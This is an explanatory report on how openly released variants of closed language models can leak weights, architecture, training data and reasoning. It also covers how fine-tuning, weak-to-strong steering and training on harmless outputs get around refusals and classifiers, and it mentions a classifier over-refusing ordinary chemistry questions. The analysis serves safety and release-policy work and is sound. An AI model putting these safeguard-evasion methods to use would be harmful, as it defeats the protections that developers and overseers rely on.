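A distilled student does not determine its teacher's weights, because a huge number of different teachers could have produced the same student. Suppose the teacher has N parameters, the student has n, and both use 16 bits per parameter. There are 2^(16N) possible sets of teacher weights and 2^(16n) possible sets of student weights. Even if training were perfectly predictable, so that a given teacher always produced the same student, the average number of teachers per student would be

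2^(16N) / 2^(16n) = 2^(16(N − n))

The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model, with 671 billion parameters, into students with as few as 1.5 billion, an example that Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, use to show how extreme such compression can be. For that pair, the exponent is about 10.7 trillion. (DeepSeek also published R1 itself, so in this case there were no secret weights to protect.)

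The counting argument rules out exact recovery, but it does not by itself show that a student is safe to publish. About 2 to the power of 840 billion possible originals fit a 4-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter model, yet the copy still reveals the parent's weights almost exactly, because those originals are nearly identical to one another. The teachers that fit a student can have completely different weights, and even different widths and depths.

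Even perfect knowledge of the teacher's behavior would not determine its weights, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but none of the outputs. A student might still help someone identify its teacher among several known models, since choosing among eight candidates takes only three bits of information.

### Several versions of one model

Publishing several fine-tuned versions of a model can give away the weights they all started from. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, demonstrated this for LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original table of weights W unchanged and learns a correction to add to it:

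W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the correction has rank 16, then B has 16 columns, A has 16 rows, and together they contain 131,072 numbers, compared with almost 16.8 million in W. The developer adds the correction to W and publishes only the sum, W′.

A simplified case shows why several sums can reveal W. Suppose each version changes just one row of the table, and no two versions change the same row. An attacker with two versions can see which rows differ but not which version has the original numbers. With three versions, each row is unchanged in at least two of them, so the numbers that match are the original ones.

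Real LoRA corrections affect the whole table, so a simple vote is not enough. Horwitz and colleagues' method alternates between estimating each version's correction and estimating the weights all the versions share, using each estimate to improve the other. It needs no training data and never runs the model. It recovered the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

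The table shows how far a typical weight was from its original value in a single fine-tuned version and after the recovery. The errors are square roots of the mean squared errors the team reports.

| Original model | Versions used | Error in one version | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer (image classifier) | 5 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (image generator) | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
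| Mistral 7B, after training on example conversations | 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral 7B, after training on people's preferences | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

These errors are far too small to affect how a model behaves. The Stable Diffusion versions came from a public website where hobbyists share them, so the attack does not depend on specially prepared models.

The attacker also needs multiple versions of the same original, all produced with LoRA. Horwitz and colleagues did not attempt the harder case of ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight independently, and in 2024 they knew of no developer that had published several versions of a foundation model aligned with LoRA. Rounding each version before release would probably disrupt the method, because rounding errors do not have the simple structure of a LoRA correction. But the rounded files would still reveal the original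 weights to within roughly the rounding error.

The attack also recovers only a model of the same size as the published versions. If a developer distilled a small model from a closed flagship and published eight LoRA versions of the small model, an attacker could recover the small model as it was before the LoRA training, but not the flagship. The recovered model might lack the refusals that the published versions learned, which is the danger Horwitz and colleagues emphasize. But this adds little risk when an attacker can remove the refusals from a published version by fine-tuning it.

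Later work has built on the attack without removing its main limits. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) uses the weights of image generators to estimate how much data they were fine-tuned on. In *LoREnc* (2026), Ahn, Kwon and colleagues still treat the original 2024 attack as the state of the art in recovering weights, and propose a defense for models that run on customers' devices. They remove a small but influential part of each weight table and store it with the adapters (the LoRA corrections), which work only with keys held in secure hardware.

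In tests by Ahn and colleagues, the defense resisted the recovery attack well and added less than 1% to the computation. It did less well against an attacker who retrained the damaged image generator. Removing the hidden part cut the score for how well pictures matched their captions from 0.267 to 0.118. Retraining on 100,000 samples raised it to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the loss, although they describe the result as far below the original.

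### What a closed model leaks by itself

Outsiders can also learn about a closed model by querying it, so a release adds risk only if it reveals something queries don't. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted some weights from commercial models through queries, without using a released variant.

Their attack used the last layer of the model, which turns a list of internal numbers into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The length of that list is the model's width. Suppose a toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and gives the logits (1, 0, 2, 1) for one prompt and (0, 1, 1, 3) for another. The logits for every other prompt must be a combination of these two lists. For example, twice the first plus the second gives (2, 1, 5, 5). An outsider can find the width by collecting lists of logits until new ones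 are always combinations of the old ones. These lists also reveal the last layer's weights, apart from an unknown transformation that mixes their columns.

OpenAI's service did not show full lists of logits, but the team could reconstruct them because the service let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. For OpenAI's small Ada model, finding the width cost about $1 and extracting the whole last layer cost about $4. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, finding the width cost $200 for one and $800 for the other. The team did not extract the last layer of either version, to keep the weights secure, but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 to $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the widths, and both OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

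The attack reveals only the last layer, which is a small part of a large model, whereas a quantized copy reveals every layer. In gpt-oss-120b, the last layer has 201,088 rows and 2,880 columns, or about 579 million weights, which is 0.5% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second one.

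Today's services leak less, at least to an attacker on a budget. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, assumed that a service shows only the probability of each token it generates and how long it takes to respond. In tests on 32 open models, they estimated width with an average error of 23%. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, their estimates of depth and total size had an average error of about 53%. The method needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. At Alibaba's price of $1.50 per million input tokens for Qwen4-Max, that would cost $300,000, and probably more because many of the tokens would be output, which is priced higher.

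There may be ways to estimate a model's size that take fewer resources. Ellis and colleagues describe testing a model with questions about obscure facts, which it can answer only if it has memorized those facts, and comparing its score with those of open models of known size.

An interface can reveal a model's logits even if it hides the probabilities. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, studied an interface that shows only the generated tokens but lets users adjust their logits. Computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so the rounding after an adjustment depends on the logit's original size. Chen and Gong could work out the exact logits of two tokens in at most 52 queries, and they recovered the last layer of a small model up to the same kind of unknown transformation. However, Ellis and colleagues report that most commercial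 providers no longer let users adjust logits, which would block this attack.

A parent model is at least as wide as its pruned copy, so the copy gives outsiders an exact minimum for the parent's width, free of charge and without access to the parent. A distilled student gives no such minimum, so outsiders would learn more about the teacher's design by querying the teacher. If they cannot query it, they may learn the design only from the company's own documents.

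### Traces of GPT-5's training data in gpt-oss

A published model can also contain clues about a closed relative's training text. In the best-known example, published in September 2025, Lennart Finke used the weights of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models to show that GPT-5 had been trained on phrases found on adult websites.

The analysis depended on the tokenizer that the two model families share. Developers usually build a tokenizer by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most common neighboring pair in a large collection of text. A long phrase becomes a single token only if it was very common in that text.

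Outsiders can therefore learn something about the training data from the vocabulary alone, and OpenAI's was public before it released gpt-oss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, examined the Chinese tokens longer than two characters in the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. They classed 46.6% as polluted, mostly because they came from gambling or adult websites. They also used each token's position in the vocabulary to estimate how common it had been. They concluded that pages related to one adult performer might make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data, but only OpenAI could check that figure.

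The vocabulary is limited evidence of the model's training data because it reflects the text that OpenAI used to build the tokenizer, and OpenAI could have removed much of that text before training the model itself. Finke therefore looked for evidence in the weights.

In gpt-oss, every token has an embedding, a list of 2,880 numbers that represents it inside the model. The length, or norm, of an embedding is

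norm = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x₂₈₈₀²)

Training adjusts a token's embedding when the token appears in the training text. Developers also commonly use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If weight decay removed 0.01% per step, the embedding of a token that never appeared would shrink to 37% of its starting length after 10,000 steps. A very small length therefore suggests that the token never appeared in the training text.

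Finke found about 936 tokens with norms near 2, many of which were reserved for special purposes or corresponded to bytes that ordinary text doesn't use. The largest norms were above 200. Among English tokens, the largest belonged to common words and words typical of code and reasoning. Among tokens outside the basic Latin character set, they included words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, and many Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. Finke could not fully explain why such odd phrases had large norms, since the norms of rare tokens should have shrunk.

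The norms describe only gpt-oss. To learn about GPT-5, Finke took the Chinese tokens with the largest norms and asked several OpenAI models to translate each one and name its language, four times per model. GPT-5 uses the same vocabulary as gpt-oss, so it received each phrase as a single token and would have had no basis for translating it without having trained on that token. A model with a different tokenizer would have split the phrase into familiar pieces, which could have been enough for a correct translation. Anthropic's Claude 4, which Finke used as a control, answered every question correctly.

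Of the 49 entries in Finke's table, GPT-5 got 18 right all four times and 19 wrong all four times. The 18 successes are good evidence that GPT-5 had seen those phrases. The 19 failures are weaker evidence that it had not seen the others, since it could have seen a phrase too rarely to learn it. Four attempts is also a small sample. One phrase appears twice in the table, and GPT-5 got it right two or three times in one row but never in the other, although the rows may be different tokens that look the same.

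### Objections to the analysis

Readers who commented on the analysis questioned its method and its importance. One pointed out that an embedding's norm depends on many things besides how often the token appeared, so confirming Finke's interpretation would require controlled experiments. The same reader noted that the argument about weight decay depends on gpt-oss having separate tables for reading input tokens and choosing output tokens. If one table were used for both, every token's embedding would change constantly, whether or not the token appeared.

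The second assumption seems correct. OpenAI lists 1.16 billion parameters for the two jobs together, which is twice 201,088 × 2,880, so the model must have two tables. OpenAI does not mention weight decay in its account of the training, so that part of the argument remains a guess. But the conclusion about GPT-5 does not depend on it, because Finke used the norms only to choose which phrases to ask about.

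Another reader asked why anyone should care. Someone replied that AI companies usually filter the text they collect from across the internet, and that these phrases show the filtering could be improved. In this view, better filtering might help prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly more generally. A skeptic answered that removing offensive text makes a model more ignorant, not better behaved. For example, a model that has never seen racist language would be bad at judging whether a remark is racist.

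GPT-5 could have been trained on phrases from adult websites without being trained on the websites themselves. It was somewhat more likely to recognize phrases that appear often on the code-sharing site GitHub, where some of them occur in lists of terms for moderators to block. It could have learned those phrases from the lists.

The published weights probably added little to what outsiders could have learned about GPT-5 without them. Zhang and colleagues counted a little over 1,600 long Chinese tokens in the public vocabulary. Outsiders could ask GPT-5 about each one four times with roughly 6,400 short queries, at little cost. Using the weights shortened the list to about 50 tokens. The shared vocabulary mattered more, and OpenAI had already published it.

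Other weights contain similar clues. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, analyzed the last layers of three open models without running them and looked for groups of tokens that the layer treats alike. In Google's Gemma 2, the clearest group was English words with the long "s" that printers used before the nineteenth century, which suggests that Google trained the model on many scanned old books. The same would be true of a closed Gemini model that shared that data, but Gemma's weights cannot show whether any did.

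### What a variant remembers word for word

Models sometimes memorize passages of their training text, including private ones. If a closed parent memorized such a passage, a compressed variant might reproduce it for anyone who downloads the variant.

Quantization seems to offer little protection for the privacy of training data. *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested attacks that guess whether a given example was in a model's training data. On full-precision models, the strongest attack was right 79% to 89% of the time. In most settings, the attacks worked almost as well on copies quantized to 4 to 8 bits. Copies quantized to 2 bits leaked noticeably less, but they were much less useful.

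Distillation removes much more of the memorized text. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher and distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter student, using the same million passages for both. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as memorized if the model continued with exactly the next 50. The teacher had memorized 0.33% of the passages and the student 0.07%. A model of the student's size trained directly on the text had memorized 0.17%.

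The most relevant passages are those that the teacher memorized but the small model trained without a teacher did not, because their appearance in the student suggests that they came from the teacher. Of these 1,955 passages, the student had memorized only 18, or 0.9%. Borkar and colleagues found that students trained on text written by the teacher, instead of on its probabilities, inherited 2.7 times as many, which would still be only about 2.5%. They also mention earlier research on machine translation in which students usually inherited what their teachers had memorized, so the low rate may not hold for every task.

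In that experiment, the student trained on the same passages as its teacher, so the result does not show whether a student can learn a private passage that only the teacher saw. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found that students learned some facts their teachers had memorized even though the researchers had left those facts out of the students' training, because the teachers' probabilities for other examples contained information about them. Those experiments mostly used small models and artificial data, so they show that such leaks are possible but not how common they are in real language models.

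### Which leaks matter for safety?

A leak of the parent's weights matters most for safety. Someone with a 4-bit copy of a dangerous model can run it without classifiers or account bans and can train away its refusals, so they no longer need to attack the hosted version.

A parent's width, depth and size are mainly trade secrets. Carlini and colleagues note that people often defend this secrecy on safety grounds too, because attacks are easier to design with more information. That is plausible, but none of the studies of leaked dimensions used them in a jailbreak.

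Leaked phrases from the training data are mostly an embarrassment, although memorized personal information would be a privacy problem. The phrases might also help an attacker, because models handle some of these tokens badly. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly repeated 96% of ordinary Chinese tokens but only 54% of polluted ones. A safety classifier built on such a model might misread text that contains polluted tokens. This is speculation, and an attacker could find the tokens in the public vocabulary anyway.

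In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) showed that open models can repeat the examples developers used to turn them into assistants, sometimes almost word for word. They tested OLMo 2, whose published training data let them check the output against the real examples. Counting only close matches in wording would have missed at least nine-tenths of what the model repeated, because the model often changed details such as the numbers in a math problem. A model trained on the extracted examples recovered a meaningful part of the original's performance, so the examples would be valuable to a competitor.

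Publishing both the raw and the assistant version of a small model may reveal more about the training data than publishing only one. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses the difference between two such versions' weights to select public text that resembles the examples used to train the assistant version. Training another model on the selected text gave high accuracy, even when the text included none of the real examples.

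These examples become a safety concern if the developer also used them to train the closed parent to refuse dangerous requests. An attacker who extracted them from the variant could see which kinds of request they covered and look for kinds that were missing. Barbero and colleagues tested only open models, and their method requires control over how the software formats a conversation. Companies do not normally give users of a closed model that control, so the variant could expose shared examples that the method could not normally extract from the parent.

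## Can fine-tuning a released variant defeat the parent's safeguards?

Fine-tuning a released variant cannot switch off the parent's safeguards, because it changes only the attacker's copy. But warnings about fine-tuning often merge three claims, two of which concern the parent. The first is that fine-tuning removes the variant's own refusals. The evidence for this is strong, but it makes only the variant more dangerous. The second is that a small model without refusals can steer a larger one into answering harmful requests. This works on open models, but it requires access that closed services mostly deny. The third is that an attacker can train an open model on the parent's answers until it can do some of what the parent would refuse to do. This partly works, and it does not require an official variant.

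### Removing the variant's own refusals

Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Illusory Safety*, fine-tuned R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a student model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and released. They tested it on StrongREJECT, a benchmark in which a language model scores how specific and convincing each harmful answer is. Before fine-tuning, the student refused almost every request and scored no more than 6%. Afterward, it rarely refused and scored above 80%.

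The team tried more than 30 versions of the attack across its models. Even the request that the models refused most often got an answer seven times, so the refusal training did not reliably protect any one subject. One version of the student scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, even though the fine-tuning had destroyed its reasoning and made its answers much worse. Because high scores can mislead in this way, the team read a selection of answers from the version it reported and found that most were detailed.

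None of this affected R1 itself, and the altered student could help with harmful tasks only as far as its own abilities went.

Murphy and colleagues got similar results with three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Fine-tuning defeated these models' refusals, but only because their developers sold customers fine-tuning of the closed models themselves. An attacker could first test an attack on a downloaded variant, but that test would not include the company's screening of training data. Screening differed between companies, and an approach that got past OpenAI's appeared to fail at Anthropic. The team also thought a simple filter on the models' outputs would have stopped its attacks on all three.

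### Steering a large model with a small one

*Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a small model can undo a much larger model's refusals while the larger model is generating its answer. The researchers first compared Llama 2 models with a copy whose refusals they had removed. On harmful requests, the models' probabilities differed most for the first few tokens of the answer and became more alike as the answer went on. Once a harmful answer had begun, even the model with refusal training tended to continue it.

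One attack runs two small models alongside the large one and uses the difference between them to shift the large model's probabilities. One of the small models refuses harmful requests and the other doesn't. The attacker seems to need the largest shift at the start of an answer. The large model still supplies most of the knowledge, so its answers were significantly more harmful than those the small model without refusals wrote by itself.

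The team tested five open models from three organizations, with up to 70 billion parameters. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on two sets of harmful requests. Earlier researchers who forced Llama 2 to begin its answer with an agreeable word had succeeded 33% of the time. Two helper models with 7 billion parameters each add only about 20% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model. The helpers can also be heavily compressed, and pruning each to 1.3 billion parameters would reduce the added computation to 3.7%.

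The difficulty for an attacker is getting enough access to the large model. The attack changes the model's probabilities before each token is drawn, so the attacker must see the scores of at least the leading candidates and influence which one the model writes. Anyone who has downloaded the large model can do both, but a service that returns only finished text allows neither. Ellis and colleagues reported that most commercial providers have also stopped letting users adjust logits, the obvious way to influence the choice.

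Zhao and colleagues argue that partial probabilities would be enough, and that attackers could reconstruct probabilities a service hides. They did not test this on a closed model. Reconstruction would also be slow. Chen and Gong needed up to 52 queries to work out two logits, so comparing just two candidate tokens at every step of a 500-token answer could take 26,000 queries. Steering only the opening would take far fewer queries, but reconstruction would still depend on the same withdrawn adjustments.

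A compressed variant does have one advantage as a helper, because it normally uses the parent's tokenizer. Each of the helper's scores belongs to a token in its vocabulary. If the helper treats "cannot" as one token and the large model splits it into "can" and "not", the helper's score for "cannot" has no matching entry in the large model's vocabulary. An attacker with a helper that uses a different tokenizer would have to match the two vocabularies first. Zhao and colleagues mention existing methods for doing that, so a different tokenizer makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Siblings such as gpt-oss can also share the large model's tokenizer.

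A matching tokenizer barely helps this attack as long as the service hides the parent's probabilities. It would become useful if the company offered detailed probabilities and some control over them, perhaps as a convenience for programmers. A company that has published a variant therefore has an extra reason to be careful about such features.

### Training an open model on harmless answers

An attacker can also avoid the parent's refusals by never asking it for anything harmful. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless answers from a well-protected model could make an open model better at dangerous tasks. They chose chemical weapons tasks because Anthropic had built classifiers to block them. An open model without refusals will attempt such tasks but usually lacks the knowledge, while a closed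 model may have the knowledge but refuses.

The team collected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to harmless questions in a neighboring field and filtered out material that seemed directly useful for weapons. It then fine-tuned four open models on the answers. All four came from Hugging Face in versions that other people had already stripped of refusals. The team tested the models on eight weapons-related tasks before and after the training, and compared them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet after a jailbreak. The main measure was

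share of gap recovered = (trained open model − original open model) / (Claude − original open model)

If the original open model scores 2, Claude scores 4 and the trained model scores 2.8, the training has recovered 0.8 points of the 2-point gap, or 40%.

Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the four, recovered 24.7%. Most of the gain appears to have come from Claude, since training the open models on their own answers or on chemistry textbooks instead helped only a little or made them worse.

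Claude's refusals and classifiers did limit the attacker's gain. In a separate comparison, training Llama on answers about chemical weapons recovered 50.9% of the gap, while training it on harmless answers recovered 33.7%. Safeguards that allowed only harmless answers would therefore have reduced the gain by about a third. But training the same Llama on harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus, a newer model, recovered 71.1%, which more than made up for that reduction.

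The 71.1% is the share recovered of the gap to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though Claude 4 Opus was the teacher. In the example above, recovering 71.1% would give Llama a score of about 3.4. If Claude 4 Opus scored 6 on the same scale, Llama would have recovered only about 36% of the gap to it. The open model improves with a stronger teacher, but it may still be far behind that teacher.

Classifiers are poorly suited to stopping this attack because every question and answer looks harmless. Anthropic's 2025 demonstration system, which had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks, refused 99.92% of the team's first set of questions, but the team then found other harmless questions that it would answer. Training on those answers recovered 49.0% of the gap, about the same as the 47.2% from a comparable model without classifiers. The system had blocked the first set only by refusing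 almost every question of that kind. It also refused about 26% of the questions on a more general chemistry test, which would frustrate ordinary customers. Anthropic's later classifiers refuse far fewer harmless queries, so they would presumably let more of these questions through.

The results are weaker evidence about whether anyone could make a weapon. A language model scored the answers, and its choice of the more useful of two answers matched that of human experts 88% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched 72% of the time. When the team planted mistakes in good answers, the model lowered the score for only 50.9% of them. In chemistry a single wrong step can ruin a procedure, so a fine-tuned model could score much better and still give instructions that fail. Training on answers about less closely related sciences helped much less, and in slides on the work,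 Kaunismaa and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for biology.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as moving abilities into smaller models "with minimal performance loss". The open models in this experiment lost much more. But if a closed teacher model far exceeds the level at which its help becomes dangerous, an open student could also pass that level while remaining much weaker.

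### Why companies hide a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies usually show customers only a summary. The full version, called a reasoning trace, appears to be better training material than the summary. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, and that those given exact traces outperformed those given high-level summaries. The OpenAI report that O'Shei describes, *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), treats this as a safety problem because attackers can use the same skills.

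Someone had already tried to collect such traces on a large scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes an operation that manipulated OpenAI's models into revealing their hidden reasoning without breaking the company's encryption or entering its databases. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the activity began on July 1 and grew to 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it had stopped the operation.

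OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, were behind a "core cluster" of the activity. OpenAI published no evidence for this and told Johnson it was withholding further details for security reasons. It also said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected.

OpenAI has since made this kind of extraction much harder, at least in its own tests. O'Shei reports that attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) gives the same figures as averages over internal tests. If each of the 16,000 prompts in the July operation had been one attempt, the higher rate would have produced 8,640 traces and the lower rate 32. These counts only illustrate the size of the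 change, because the operation took place before GPT-6 Astra came out and may have used different methods from the tests.

A low success rate for known attacks also does not rule out new ones. In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* that the security company Xint had found another flaw that exposed raw reasoning from OpenAI's most advanced models. O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning because customers need to read it to notice when an automated process is going wrong, and a bad process may run longer if they can't.

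Schneier (2026), in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, quotes researchers who used a weaker model to make a stronger model's encrypted reasoning readable. This worked because the same provider hosted both models, and its system decrypted the text for the weaker one. A downloaded variant runs outside that system, so it would not help with this attack.

### Would an official variant make a better student?

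Nobody seems to have tested whether an official variant learns more from its parent than an unrelated open model of equal strength would. Kaunismaa and colleagues used student models from Meta, Alibaba and Google and teacher models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their attack worked without an official variant, so withholding one would not have stopped it.

An attacker can also choose a stronger student. The 70-billion-parameter Llama recovered more of the gap than the 8-billion-parameter one, and it probably started from a higher level. Official variants are often small because companies publish them to run cheaply or on phones. A small variant would have to learn much better than other models to make up for its size, and attackers can already choose from many capable open models, including Kimi.

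A distilled variant already writes like its parent, but this seems to give it little advantage over other models of equal strength. When Kaunismaa and colleagues trained Llama on Claude's answers about less related subjects, the gain was much smaller than with closely related ones, even though the answers had a similar length and format. A distilled variant may also have less left to learn from the parent's outputs, since it has already trained on them. In a similar result, Angell and colleagues found that distilling within a model family barely changed how similar the models were.

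The variant's own reasoning could be more useful to an attacker. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can read everything it writes, including reasoning that a hosted service would hide. If the developer had trained the variant on the parent's full reasoning traces, the variant would imitate the reasoning that the service hides. An attacker could collect as many of these imitations as they wanted, with no account for the developer to ban, and use them to train a stronger open model.

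This is speculative, and the imitations would contain the variant's mistakes, but OpenAI's finding about exact traces makes it plausible. Developers who trained the variant on summaries would reveal less of how the parent reasons, but would probably also produce a weaker variant.

### Subliminal learning and shared weights

A variant that starts from the parent's weights could have another advantage because of subliminal learning, the effect that led the student in the earlier example to love owls after training on its teacher's lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and found it between models that started from the same weights, but not between models that started from different ones. According to the theory summarized in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), when two models start from the same weights, imitating the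 teacher tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's had moved, whatever the data is about.

A very simple model shows why. Suppose a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so that its output for a list of inputs x is w · x. Giving the teacher a trait changes its weights from w₀ to w₀ + d. A student that still has the weights w₀ will then differ from the teacher by d · x. One training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

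change = η × (d · x) × x

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the step brings the student closer to the trait, multiply the change by d:

movement toward the trait = η × (d · x)²

A square is never negative, so no input moves the student away from the trait, and most inputs move it closer.

Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights (1, 1), and the trait changes the teacher's to (1.2, 1.1). For the input (1, 1), the teacher outputs 2.3 and the student outputs 2. Training with a step size of 0.1 raises each of the student's weights by 0.03, and the trait also raised both weights. A student that starts from (3, 1) instead outputs 4, which is above the teacher's 2.3, so the same training lowers each of its weights by 0.17, in the opposite direction from the trait. This student's output on this input moves closer to the teacher's, but the student has not acquired the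 trait.

Later experiments show that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia, a family of small open models. They gave teachers a preference for an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from unaltered models. The table shows how often a student's preference was stronger than every control's, and the median gain among those students.

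| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Preferences passed between unrelated models, but much less often and much more weakly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), however, tested OLMo and Qwen models as teachers for each other and concluded that none of three animal preferences transferred in either direction. Researchers also disagree about why preferences transfer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA fine-tuning, but Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained all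 of a model's weights without LoRA.

The advantage of starting from the same weights may disappear when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using the same model, and a preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. An outsider who can collect only text from a closed parent cannot train a student this way, but the developer can. An official distilled student might therefore inherit unintended traits from its parent even if it started from different weights.

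### What this implies for released variants

Subliminal learning matters most for pruned variants. A pruned copy starts with some of the parent's weights, so the two may share a starting point that no unrelated model has. If an attacker trained the copy on the parent's harmless answers, the copy might pick up more from the parent than the answers contain. Tang and colleagues found strong transfer between versions of one model saved at different points late in its training, so further training does not necessarily break the connection. But pruning also changes the model's size, and nobody has tested whether the connection survives both pruning and heavy retraining.

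The effect probably makes little difference for the other kinds of variant. A distilled student that began from its own random weights does not share a starting point with its teacher. A plain quantized copy already has the parent's abilities, so an attacker does not need to transfer them.

It is also unclear what could pass between models this way. Most experiments have used preferences for animals, which a model can express by favoring a few words. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that other researchers have transferred backdoors and the simple ability to predict the outputs of a small random network. Detailed knowledge of chemistry would be much harder to transfer, and a larger parent may have knowledge that its smaller copy cannot hold. The attacker also can't choose which traits the copy inherits, so if hidden traits do pass to it, the parent's tendency to refuse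 might be among them.

An experiment could measure how much more an open model learns from a related closed model than from an unrelated one. Researchers would need closed models from two companies and an open relative of each, with the two open models about equally capable. They would train each open model separately on each closed model's answers, then test it on a difficult but harmless skill, such as an unfamiliar kind of programming. If each open model learned more from its own relative, the relationship between them would be the most likely explanation. On current evidence, any such advantage for a distilled variant is probably small compared with the effect of choosing a stronger student or teacher.

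A developer that publishes a distilled variant puts some of the parent's abilities into an open model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards, and notes that leading laboratories routinely distill their own models for customers. A variant distilled by the developer is normally trained to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can remove those refusals, as DeepSeek's shows. An attacker can then use whatever dangerous abilities the variant inherited without querying the parent. The developer can at least measure those abilities by fine-tuning the variant as an attacker would before deciding whether to release it.

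## When is it safe to release the small model first, or the small model only?

Publishing a small model is unlikely to endanger a related closed model if the small model doesn't contain the closed model's weights, attacks found on it rarely work on the closed model, and external safeguards cover the most dangerous requests. Developers have explained several releases in detail since 2019, but the tests they describe mostly measure what the published model can do by itself.

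If a developer publishes the small model first and the large one later, the small model can help attackers against a closed system only during the months between the two releases. If the developer publishes only the small model, attackers can use it for as long as the large model stays in service.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

Staged release means releasing a system gradually over a planned period, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives OpenAI's GPT-2 as an example. When OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four sizes because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts on social media. It then released the other sizes about three months apart. The table includes scores from a survey by Cornell University researchers of how credible people found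 the models' writing.

| Parameters | Published in 2019 | Credibility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | – |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's reasons for releasing GPT-2 in stages. Larger models wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI expected them to be more dangerous. The gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study each model and use the findings to decide about the next, and gave the public time to adjust. Four partner research groups also studied GPT-2, with access to larger models under legal agreements or through a secure interface.

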